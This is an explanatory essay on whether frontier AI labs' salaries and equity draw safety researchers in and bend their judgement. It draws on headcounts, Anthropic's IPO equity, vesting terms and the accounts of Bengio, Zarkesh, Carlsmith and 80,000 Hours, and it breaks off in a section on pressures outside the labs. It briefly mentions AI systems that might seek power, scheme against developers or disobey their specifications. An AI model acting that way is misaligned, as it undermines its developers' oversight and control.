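# How career incentives draw AI safety researchers to frontier labs, and whether they change their views

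## Where AI safety researchers work and how they are paid

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence might do. Much of it is technical. Researchers train models to behave as their developers intend, try to understand what happens inside a neural network, and test whether a model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Others work on policy, such as the rules governments might set for the companies building the strongest systems. The term "safety researcher" covers all of them, whoever pays their salary.

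AI safety researchers work for four kinds of employers. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Universities have research groups led by individual professors. Nonprofits include METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that nobody can fully trust. Several governments also run institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

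Frontier labs pay AI safety researchers much more than other employers do, and they also build the systems that the research is supposed to make safe. Critics have long argued that money draws researchers into the labs and then leads them to see the risks as less serious. Defenders reply that researchers go where they can do the most useful work, and that those who change their minds at the labs do so because of what they learn there. Testing either view requires data on where safety researchers work and how much they are paid.

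### How many people, and where

The field has no census, but according to *Safety Research & Resources*, organisations that present themselves as AI safety groups had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025 and about 500 people in governance and policy. Of the technical researchers, roughly 90 worked at frontier labs, 130 in university groups, 50 in government institutes and 350 at nonprofits and small companies. The UK AI Security Institute employed the most, about 50, followed by Anthropic with about 40. In governance and policy, the European AI Office had about 50 people and the UK institute another 25.

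These are estimates, mostly from organisations' websites, and they are probably low. The total includes ten technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of the center's members would count 18. Many academics also do safety work without calling it that. *Safety Research & Resources* cites a far larger figure from 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, which counts "several thousand people" by including researchers throughout the labs and academia.

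The uncertainty is worse for the labs. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Yet the 2025 estimates give OpenAI only about 25 people, 15 technical and ten in governance. A few months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. More likely, the two counts define "safety" differently, and Mentat notes that the 373 comes with no definition. A broad definition would include someone who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, while a narrow one would class that person as a product engineer.

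The share of technical safety researchers who work at labs depends on which count is used. On the narrow count, it is about one in seven. Replacing the 90 with Olson's 373 raises it to about two in five, but that calculation mixes two definitions and only serves to show the range.

AI safety research has plenty of newcomers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are likely to finish a research fellowship in the field during 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Competition between employers and the accompanying pay gap probably have the greatest effect on the much smaller number of people with a research record.

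### Salaries

The pay gap is the difference between what a lab and another employer would pay the same person, including equity. Nobody publishes that figure, so it has to be estimated from other data.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 are the best public source on pay at the labs. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) takes the company's pay bill for the third quarter of 2026 from its updated prospectus. The average was $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. This is only a rough guide to what safety researchers earn, because it includes other staff, such as lawyers and salespeople. It also appears to be based on the headcount at the end of the quarter. Because the company was still hiring quickly, the cost per person actually at work during the quarter was probably somewhat higher.

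The most sought-after AI specialists earn well above the average. Kabir puts their total annual packages in the seven-figure range, and mentions a researcher who left Meta a year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. One informal estimate from 2024 put pay for mid-level researchers and engineers at the large labs at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity.

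The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar US federal employees, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, which only senior staff in expensive cities reach. Anthropic's average cost per employee was more than six times that amount. This comparison slightly overstates the difference in pay, because an employer's costs can include benefits and taxes that a salary scale leaves out, but those couldn't plausibly account for the whole gap.

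Nonprofits and universities have more freedom to set pay than a civil service does. In the United States, a nonprofit must list the pay of its leading staff in its annual tax return, so donors and rivals can see what it offers, and a generous donor can fund higher salaries. But a charity cannot offer equity, because it has no owners and therefore no shares to give staff. The same is true of public institutes and nearly all universities.

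### Equity, and what it costs to leave

Equity means shares, or rights to shares, in the employer, given as part of pay. Labs use two main forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, the exercise price, which normally equals the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, free of charge, once the employee has met certain conditions. (Some employee shares are not pay in any useful sense. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries votes on a few matters and no economic rights.)

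Granted equity usually becomes the employee's own over time, on what is called a vesting schedule, and employees who leave early usually lose whatever has not vested. Many technology companies spread a grant over four years with a one-year cliff, meaning that nothing vests during the first twelve months, then a quarter of the grant vests at once, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly.

A hypothetical researcher is granted 10,000 shares on those terms, worth $830,000 at a share price of $83. If the researcher resigns in month ten, they get none of them. Staying two more months would have brought 2,500 shares worth $207,500, or $103,750 a month on top of salary. After the cliff, if the remainder vests monthly, each month brings about 208 shares, worth about $17,300. A researcher with doubts about the employer therefore has a much stronger financial reason to keep quiet and stay in month ten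 than in month fourteen. Terms differ between labs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's stock starts to vest after six months; he forfeited all of his but kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Before a listing, employees mostly depend on tender offers, in which the company or its investors offer to buy staff shares at a set price. An initial public offering, or IPO, creates an open market for the shares. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. Existing shareholders were selling only about 24 million of those shares, so nearly all of the money went to the company and most staff wealth remained in unsold shares. Two days later, when Anthropic (2026) closed the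 sale, the banks running it had exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's staff equity awards were larger than its public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. At the IPO price of $83 a share, the pool averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. That cost is small, because the average exercise price was $2.91 a share. EconoTimes warns that the average does not describe any actual employee, since the prospectus does not show how the awards are spread. Founders and early staff presumably hold far more than last year's recruits, and some of the options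 may belong to people who have left.

The restricted stock units matter more for keeping researchers in place. None had met their service condition on the day trading began, so their holders would get them only by staying. At the offer price, the units were worth about $85 billion, or roughly $16 million per employee.

Staff also could not sell all their vested shares right away. A lock-up bars existing holders from selling for a period after an IPO, so that they do not swamp the market. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Four more releases between December 15 and February 2 allow a wider group of holders to sell about 1.3 billion shares. Another 1.7 billion can be sold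 after the company reports its annual results, and the rest over the following year. The share price moves a good deal in the meantime. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed on their second day at $88.30, which would have cut the value of the hypothetical researcher's 2,500 shares from $278,750 to $220,750.

It is unclear whether a public listing makes employees more likely to stay at a lab or to leave. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected the listing to make many of Anthropic's employees millionaires, if not billionaires. Employees who can sell enough vested stock to live on need the job less, but they may have a reason to stay if they have millions more still to vest.

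The pay gap between labs and universities can mean two different amounts. A researcher choosing between offers from a lab and a university values the lab's equity at what they expect it to be worth. A researcher thinking of leaving the lab three years later compares a university salary with equity at its current price, which may be many times what anyone expected. The gap can therefore be modest when a researcher joins and enormous when they consider leaving, so we can't infer much about one gap from evidence about the other.

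### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether higher pay changes where safety researchers work is a separate question from whether working at a lab changes their views on AI's risks or on what counts as acceptable practice. Higher pay might draw many researchers to labs without changing their opinions. Researchers might also join for reasons unrelated to money, then gradually adopt its view after years among colleagues who think the company is doing good.

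The second question is the harder one to test, because people in different jobs may have disagreed all along. Selection is a difference in views that existed before people took different jobs. Influence is a change in views that holding the job caused. Together they make up whatever gap a survey finds:

*gap in views afterwards = difference before joining + average change caused by joining*

Suppose that researchers estimate in a survey how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The average estimate is 20% among those who joined labs and 40% among those who stayed at universities and nonprofits. The two invented histories below both lead to this result.

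| | Joiners before | Joiners after | Stayers before | Stayers after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20 points |
| Influence only | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20 points |

In the first case, the labs hired people who were already less worried and the job did not change their views, so selection explains the whole 20-point gap. In the second, both groups started with the same estimate and the job lowered the joiners' estimate from 40% to 20%, so influence explains the whole gap. Any mixture of the two is also possible, such as joiners who start at 30% and fall to 20%. A single survey taken afterwards cannot distinguish between these cases, however many people it reaches, so someone has to survey the same people before and after they take the job.

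Repeated surveys can also mislead. The effect of joining a lab is the difference between what joiners now think and what they would have thought had they stayed out. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers have to use non-joiners as a comparison. Suppose both groups start with a risk estimate of 40%, and a run of alarming incidents then raises the non-joiners' estimate to 50% while the joiners' stays at 40%. A researcher who looked only at the joiners would conclude that the job had no effect. But if the joiners would otherwise have reacted to the incidents as the non-joiners did, the job lowered their estimate by ten points.

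Departures can also make it look as if a lab has changed its researchers' views. Suppose a lab hires 100 people, half of whom put the risk at 10% and half at 30%, for an average of 20%. If the more worried half resigns, the average among those who remain drops to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers who survey only current staff could easily mistake this drop for the lab's influence, so a sound study has to keep following the people who leave.

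Selection can also favour people who are more worried about AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. These people were already more worried than most of their profession when they arrived. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. This could happen because working there changes people's views, or just because the thousands hired later never shared the founders' fears.

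Working at a lab can influence researchers' views through evidence or through financial incentives. One researcher might lower a risk estimate from 40% to 20% after seeing that the lab's unpublished safeguards are better than expected. Another might make the same revision because 40% became uncomfortable to believe while they waited for their shares to vest. Before-and-after surveys would show the same change in both cases.

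## The view that lab jobs bend safety researchers' judgement

Yoshua Bengio thinks AI researchers are prone to underrate the dangers of their work, because he did so himself. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" in order to continue the research he loved. He told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that others would fix them in time.

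Bengio calls this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants to be true. He stopped reasoning this way after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI was much further along than he had assumed, and he could no longer stand the cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against a belief.

He now asks lab employees to consider whether they are making the same mistake. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the labs' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He says each American company claims it must develop the technology first because only it would use it morally, and he rejects that claim. He advises anyone who puts safety first to leave.

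Bengio had made a stronger claim in January, in an interview for Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026). He told her that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition pushes them towards seeing their own work as inherently beneficial. "We don't even allow certain thoughts to arise," he said, if they threaten that self-image. This would be harder to detect than ordinary motivated reasoning, which produces an argument that other people can check. A survey would miss it because respondents would be answering honestly.

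Bengio's own case did not involve a lab salary. He gave a longer account in 2023, within months of changing his mind, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had been doing research since 1986 and had built his career and identity around the idea of bringing something good to society and science. He read an advance copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI, and understood the argument, but he continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". If attachment to the work was enough to bias a professor, moving from a lab to a university would not necessarily remove the bias.

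It is also unclear how much of his change of mind came from overcoming a bias. Before ChatGPT, he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take between 5 and 20 years. Someone with no attachment to the field could have revised their estimate in the same way after seeing the same systems. The best evidence of bias is that he understood Russell's argument several years before he acted on it, but even this is weak because many of his colleagues also thought the danger was distant.

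Bengio has an interest too. His October letter is partly a recruiting pitch for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He mentions that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. In January he told Goldman that his research there had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" about solving the problem, and he admitted that few people who worry about catastrophic risk agree with him. If people tend to believe their own work is beneficial, his optimism deserves the same scrutiny as the labs'. He might well accept this, since he wrote in 2023 that cognitive biases probably still affected his thinking and urged people on both sides of the debate to examine their motives.

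### How a wish to do good can justify racing

Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes how this kind of bias might develop inside a lab. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing the letter. His job was not safety research, but his argument does not depend on that.

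Zarkesh still thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. An employee who shares that belief has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to stay ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because falling behind would give the lead to someone worse. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case seemed to need to be for any decision that might make Anthropic lose its position. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress there. Eventually, he wrote, it came to see faster progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. It also loosened some of its safety commitments along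 the way.

This reasoning works only if the competitors are worse. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic therefore has "an institutional incentive to maintain a pessimistic view of its competitors' intentions", especially OpenAI's.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on this opinion. Suppose a lab's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if their own lab leads and 30% if a rival does. Speeding up would raise their chance of leading from 40% to 60%, but it would also add two percentage points to the total risk because everyone would have less time to prepare.

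| Risk if a rival leads | Total risk without speeding up | Total risk after speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% + 2% = 20% |
| 15% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15% = 13% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% + 2% = 14% |

If a safety researcher thinks a rival lab has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, and that their own lab's risk is lower, speeding up to beat the rival looks like the responsible choice. If they come to trust the rival more and lower their estimate to 15%, below their own lab's risk, speeding up makes a catastrophe more likely. They can then no longer defend what their lab is doing, even though they have learned nothing new about it.

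In this example, even an unpaid volunteer who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would have a reason to avoid thinking well of the rival, so the bias doesn't require greed. It affects beliefs about competitors rather than beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Staff could be terrified of AI and still misjudge whether their own lab should be racing to build it, so a survey limited to the risk of catastrophe would not detect the bias.

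Zarkesh thinks individuals feel the same pressure, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. The better they think of their competitors, the harder it is to avoid that thought. He also found it difficult to notice his biases while surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who shared them. He had begun to question Anthropic's effect on the world before he resigned, but says he didn't fully appreciate how motivated his reasoning had been until he left.

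Having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders couldn't be trusted to control such a powerful technology, and the founders may have been right. Zarkesh himself accepts that Anthropic's distrust has historical causes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter.

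Anthropic has also made decisions that would be hard to explain if it always put staying ahead first. Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next large training run, bringing in outside evaluators and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. So the incentive he describes at most makes such decisions rarer than they should be.

### Four ways a job could change beliefs

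The view that lab jobs bias researchers' judgement is hard for a lab researcher to rebut, because admitting to motivated reasoning confirms it and critics can treat a denial as a symptom. The view can be tested only if its proponents specify how the job changes beliefs, since different causes should affect different people at different times.

Money is the most obvious cause. Employees with a lot of equity could lose money if their company slowed down, so they have a reason not to conclude that it should. Another cause is identity, which is the main one in both Bengio's and Zarkesh's accounts. People who took a job to do good don't want to find out that it does harm. People also tend to adopt the views of their colleagues, particularly if they rarely talk to anyone else about the subject.

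The last cause is filtered information. Lab staff see unpublished results, but only those their employer chose to produce and share, and they may stop listening to people who haven't seen those results. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger of a similar effect from secret clearances. He said that people who gain access to secrets soon see everyone without it as a fool, and take two or three years to learn how limited and inaccurate the secret information can be.

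| Cause | Whose views should change most | When they should change | What should happen after they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff with the most equity at stake | As the equity becomes more valuable | Views change back once the shares are sold or forfeited, but not while the person still holds them |
| Identity | Staff who joined to do good, whatever their pay | As they invest more effort and reputation in the work | Views change when the person finds another role to be proud of |
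| Colleagues | Staff with few contacts outside the lab | Gradually, towards the average view of the team | Views drift towards those of the new colleagues, even if the person keeps the shares |
| Filtered information | Staff with the most access to unpublished work | Soon after they gain access | Views change as the information goes out of date or the person hears other evidence |

Money and identity both push researchers towards conclusions that suit the company, but the other two causes need not. Worried colleagues could make a newcomer more worried about AI, and so could alarming unpublished results. Filtered information is also hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. One test is whether well-informed outsiders move towards the insiders' view after a lab publishes the results. If they do, the insiders had probably learned something real, and if they don't, something else is probably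 sustaining the insiders' view.

Some evidence contradicts the simplest version of the money explanation, that wealth makes people complacent about AI. Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that more senior employees are generally more concerned about extinction. Senior employees probably own the most equity, so if money were the main influence, they should be less concerned.

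Marks was giving an impression, though, and selection could explain the pattern. The early employees who came from the AI safety community were already worried, and many of them are probably senior now. Evan Hubinger's former colleague Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger, who puts the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, had been working on the problem long before language models made anyone rich. Equity may still have made these people less worried than they would otherwise be.

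A lab job might also change what researchers say in public without changing what they believe. Ishual and Bagiński write in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people who join labs to reduce the risk of extinction think the race between the labs is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). If this is right, outsiders who judge by public statements will overestimate how far lab staff have come to share their employers' views.

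### The break between Anthropic and its former allies

For most of Anthropic's history, people who worked on AI safety elsewhere were among its closest allies. Nolan reports that some prominent figures broke with the company in the months before its stock-market listing in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher and co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

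An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safe and a careful developer can also succeed commercially. The spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Both the company and its critics think the technology might be disastrous, but they disagree about whether Anthropic makes a disaster less likely by building it.

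The break could have happened without money or colleagues changing the minds of Anthropic's staff. The critics might have become more alarmed while the staff's views stayed the same, and many of the company's later recruits probably had no earlier allegiance to abandon. Adler's remark doesn't settle the matter, because he was describing the opinions of people he knows, who may not be typical.

Opinion outside the company is also more mixed than the protest suggests. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with making real sacrifices to take bold stands and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He thinks people's opinion of Anthropic depends largely on how hard they believe it is to make advanced AI safe. In his view, Anthropic could plausibly succeed if good operations and sincere concern are enough, but if the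 problem is much harder, the outlook is grim whichever company leads. People could disagree about the difficulty for technical reasons, without anyone's judgement having been distorted.

A lasting break between Anthropic's staff and its critics could still distort judgement on both sides, because each group would hear mostly from people who already agree with it. Zarkesh urges his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, according to IT之家.

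### What people say after they leave

In the three months after he resigned, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. His perspective shifted more than he had expected, and some of the doubts that had led him to resign became much stronger. He believes leaving let him see what he had missed.

However, someone who has given up colleagues, status and unvested shares to leave a job also has a motive to think badly of the employer, because that would justify leaving. Zarkesh's new contacts also probably included more of Anthropic's critics than his old ones did. If colleagues and a wish to feel good about his choices biased him while he was at Anthropic, they could have biased him in the other direction after he left.

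His doubts began before he resigned and helped cause his resignation, so they were not purely a product of hindsight. IT之家 also reports that he described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he still worked there, although he didn't yet see that its distrust of other labs might be turning potential partners into enemies. But this is his own recollection. Messages or notes from the time would be better evidence, because his later actions could not have influenced them.

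Other people who resigned describe researchers who still see the danger but have concluded that they can't stop it by leaving. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, says many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Coxon, in a passage Bengio quotes, recalls an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. The conclusion that leaving wouldn't stop the danger may be correct, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep the job, and it depends on the same low opinion of the alternatives that Zarkesh came to question.

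We can't tell from such accounts how common these experiences are. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. Those who leave and still think well of the company have less reason to publish a letter about it, and current employees with doubts may keep them private.

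## The view that conviction and evidence explain the moves and the beliefs

The simplest reason for a safety researcher to join a frontier lab is to get better resources for their research. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. Someone at the lab who wants to know whether a new model deceives its users can study it during development and may be able to get its training changed, while outsiders usually have to wait until the model is released.

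Many safety researchers were also worried about AI before the field paid well. According to Benton, Hubinger started almost a decade ago, so he can hardly have taken up the subject for the money, though money could still affect where he works now and what he accepts there. Some lab employees also call for restraint in public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for ways to pace AI development, had 1,134 signatures from lab employees, 867 of them named, according to akrolsmir's copy.

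Influence attracts people too. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes choosing between a job at Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. He was leaning towards OpenAI because the Anthropic job seemed stressful. Then an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks he made up his mind at that moment. He was writing from memory about four years later, and because both offers came from labs, his story is weak evidence of how people choose between a lab and a nonprofit. It does show that someone can choose a lab for a reason other than pay, though being close to power is flattering as well as useful for reducing risk.

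### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Before Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he explained his decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he came to lead a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. He also wrote reports there on whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. He said that at Anthropic he would help write the model spec, which sets out how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave.

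Carlsmith thought working on an AI's spec might be the best way for him to help, but he wasn't confident. One objection is that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their spec, so a better one won't help much. He gave this some weight but still expected the spec's content to matter, partly because an AI could cause a catastrophe by faithfully following badly chosen instructions. He also wanted to see how frontier AI development works in practice, having written about it from a distance for years.

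He estimated that, averaged over the possible outcomes, Anthropic does more good than harm. He thought it was unusually likely to do alignment research on frontier models and publish it, demonstrate alarming behaviour in models, and push for the right regulation. He weighed this against its contribution to the AI race, to faster progress and to risky deployment. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

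He saw weaknesses in this argument. Anyone imagining a world without Anthropic also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He was wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would cripple its business. He was less sure of his estimate than he wanted to be.

The estimate didn't settle his decision, because he thinks a person can do good work at a company that does harm overall. Employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but their own projects may push the other way:

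*effect of taking the job = effect of making the company stronger + effect of the person's own safety work*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's overall effect on the world is −1,000 and that one more employee magnifies it by 0.1%, adding −1. If that employee's safety research is worth +3, taking the job has a net effect of +2. But if the same person could have done +4 at a nonprofit, taking the lab job leaves the world 2 worse off than the alternative. A lab job can pass Carlsmith's test and still be the wrong choice. He knew this, and said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He chose not to explain his thinking on that comparison, so readers can't check what is probably the most important step.

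Working for a harmful company may also be morally impermissible even if it has good consequences. On this question, Carlsmith relied on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work at labs, citing Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another Anthropic safety researcher, as examples. A critic could ask how much knowing and liking these people shapes his intuition.

### How he answered the worries about lab jobs

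Some people think safety advocates should focus on slowing or halting AI development, and that they can do this better from outside the labs. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important, but he didn't want to rely on it entirely. He also thought labs could promote restraint themselves by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

He accepted that Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's best people, which could encourage groupthink, make others reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field exposed if the company goes wrong. He replied that his project was best done at Anthropic and that having many safety colleagues in one place has benefits, but beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

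Before joining, he negotiated terms for his public speech. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he planned to keep the communications staff informed. He still expected some informal pressure, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he wanted to.

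Distorted views are harder to guard against through negotiation. Carlsmith acknowledged that a company can become an echo chamber and that people absorb the opinions around them. His safeguards were that he had already published many of his core views and that he planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently. But he refused to commit in advance to "learning nothing that moves my worldview closer" to that of Anthropic's staff, because he did not see a strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

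This is the best short statement of the case against treating every change of mind as corruption. A researcher who promised never to move towards colleagues' views would have to ignore good evidence whenever it supported those views. Critics would warn that a researcher's future conclusions could seem reasonable to him even if they were not.

He was also concerned that people would take his move as an endorsement. It partly was, because he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors. But he thought he was much more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try.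 He still didn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some competitors would carry on.

So the prospect of a lab job had not made Carlsmith complacent about the danger. The essay cannot show whether the job later changed his views, because he published it about two weeks before he started.

### The dispute over his equity

Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave, or to see Anthropic's shares lose value. A commenter named Adam thought this was insufficient. He argued that someone evaluating Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training was unsafe. He also thought staff should ideally avoid other AI investments, but considered shares in their own employer a much more serious conflict because staff can affect the value of those shares.

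An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that the equity barely affected their decisions. They had pledged half of it to charity. Many colleagues wanted to support the same causes and held shares worth vastly more in total, so the employee's own shares added only about 1% to their altruistic reasons for wanting the company to succeed. They also couldn't recall thinking about their shares when they argued internally for measures that would cost Anthropic money. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders needn't believe them, and said that social surroundings and a stable, high-status job were much larger sources of bias.

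The 1% figure shows that giving up the shares wouldn't remove the incentive, but the incentive could still be strong. If good causes stand to receive a fortune when Anthropic prospers, an employee who cares about them has a powerful reason to want it to prosper, even if they spend none of the money on themselves. This resembles the unselfish bias that Zarkesh described, but with a great deal of money involved.

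Carlsmith conceded more than the employee did. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would do a lot to fix it. Equity could bias a safety evaluation, and it could also lead someone who judged the risk correctly to choose what was best for shareholders. But the sum was "enough that I don't turn it down casually". He wanted to be able to donate, and also valued security, freedom in his career and the ability to help his family or raise children. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the role.

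Carlsmith said he gave weight to both conviction and money, which makes it hard to sort researchers by which one they follow. Someone can join mainly out of conviction and still acquire a financial interest that makes it harder to leave.

### A middle position

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on lab jobs as "it's complicated". It bases this advice on three surveys of people it regards as experts. It thinks a lab job is the best available way for some of its readers to reduce the risk from AI, but that other jobs at the same companies could be extremely harmful. It favours roles in safety research, governance and information security, which may reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. It advises people to avoid most other roles unless they have great confidence in the company's leadership, because those roles mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress.

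80,000 Hours has become somewhat more cautious. In June 2023 it wrote that "many roles" at leading labs had high potential to reduce risk, but by the August 2024 update it had changed "many" to "some".

It also rejects the argument, which might comfort someone in a harmful job, that another applicant would do the work anyway. A company hires the person it expects to do the job best, so the next applicant would probably do it less well, and harmful work does more harm when it is done well. Benton's former colleagues worry instead that less conscientious people would replace them. That argument is stronger for safety staff, whose replacements might do less to reduce risk, than for people who make models more capable.

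According to the review, a newcomer's beliefs might change because colleagues make good arguments, or "simply because of the influence of those around you". 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. But many of its readers think those companies don't take them seriously enough. Drifting towards the company's view is bad if such a reader was right to begin with, and an improvement if not.

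The review also warns of "golden handcuffs", pay arrangements that lead people to stay after they think they should leave. It suggests that lab jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to oneself, particularly after receiving an offer.

Even a good reason for taking a lab job may not be a reason to stay. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples. Current OpenAI employees complained about the company's political activities, which led the company to make clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led governance there, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there on policy, went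 on to co-write *AI 2027*, an influential forecast.

### Pressures on researchers outside the labs

According to the symmetry argument, if a job can bias the judgement of people inside labs, it can presumably do the same to people outside them. Nonprofits depend on donors, many of whom give because they think AI is dangerous, so a nonprofit researcher who concluded that the danger was small would be arguing against their own job. Carlsmith's earlier work is open to the same suspicion, because Open Philanthropy paid him to examine the beliefs behind its spending on AI and he concluded that the risk was serious.

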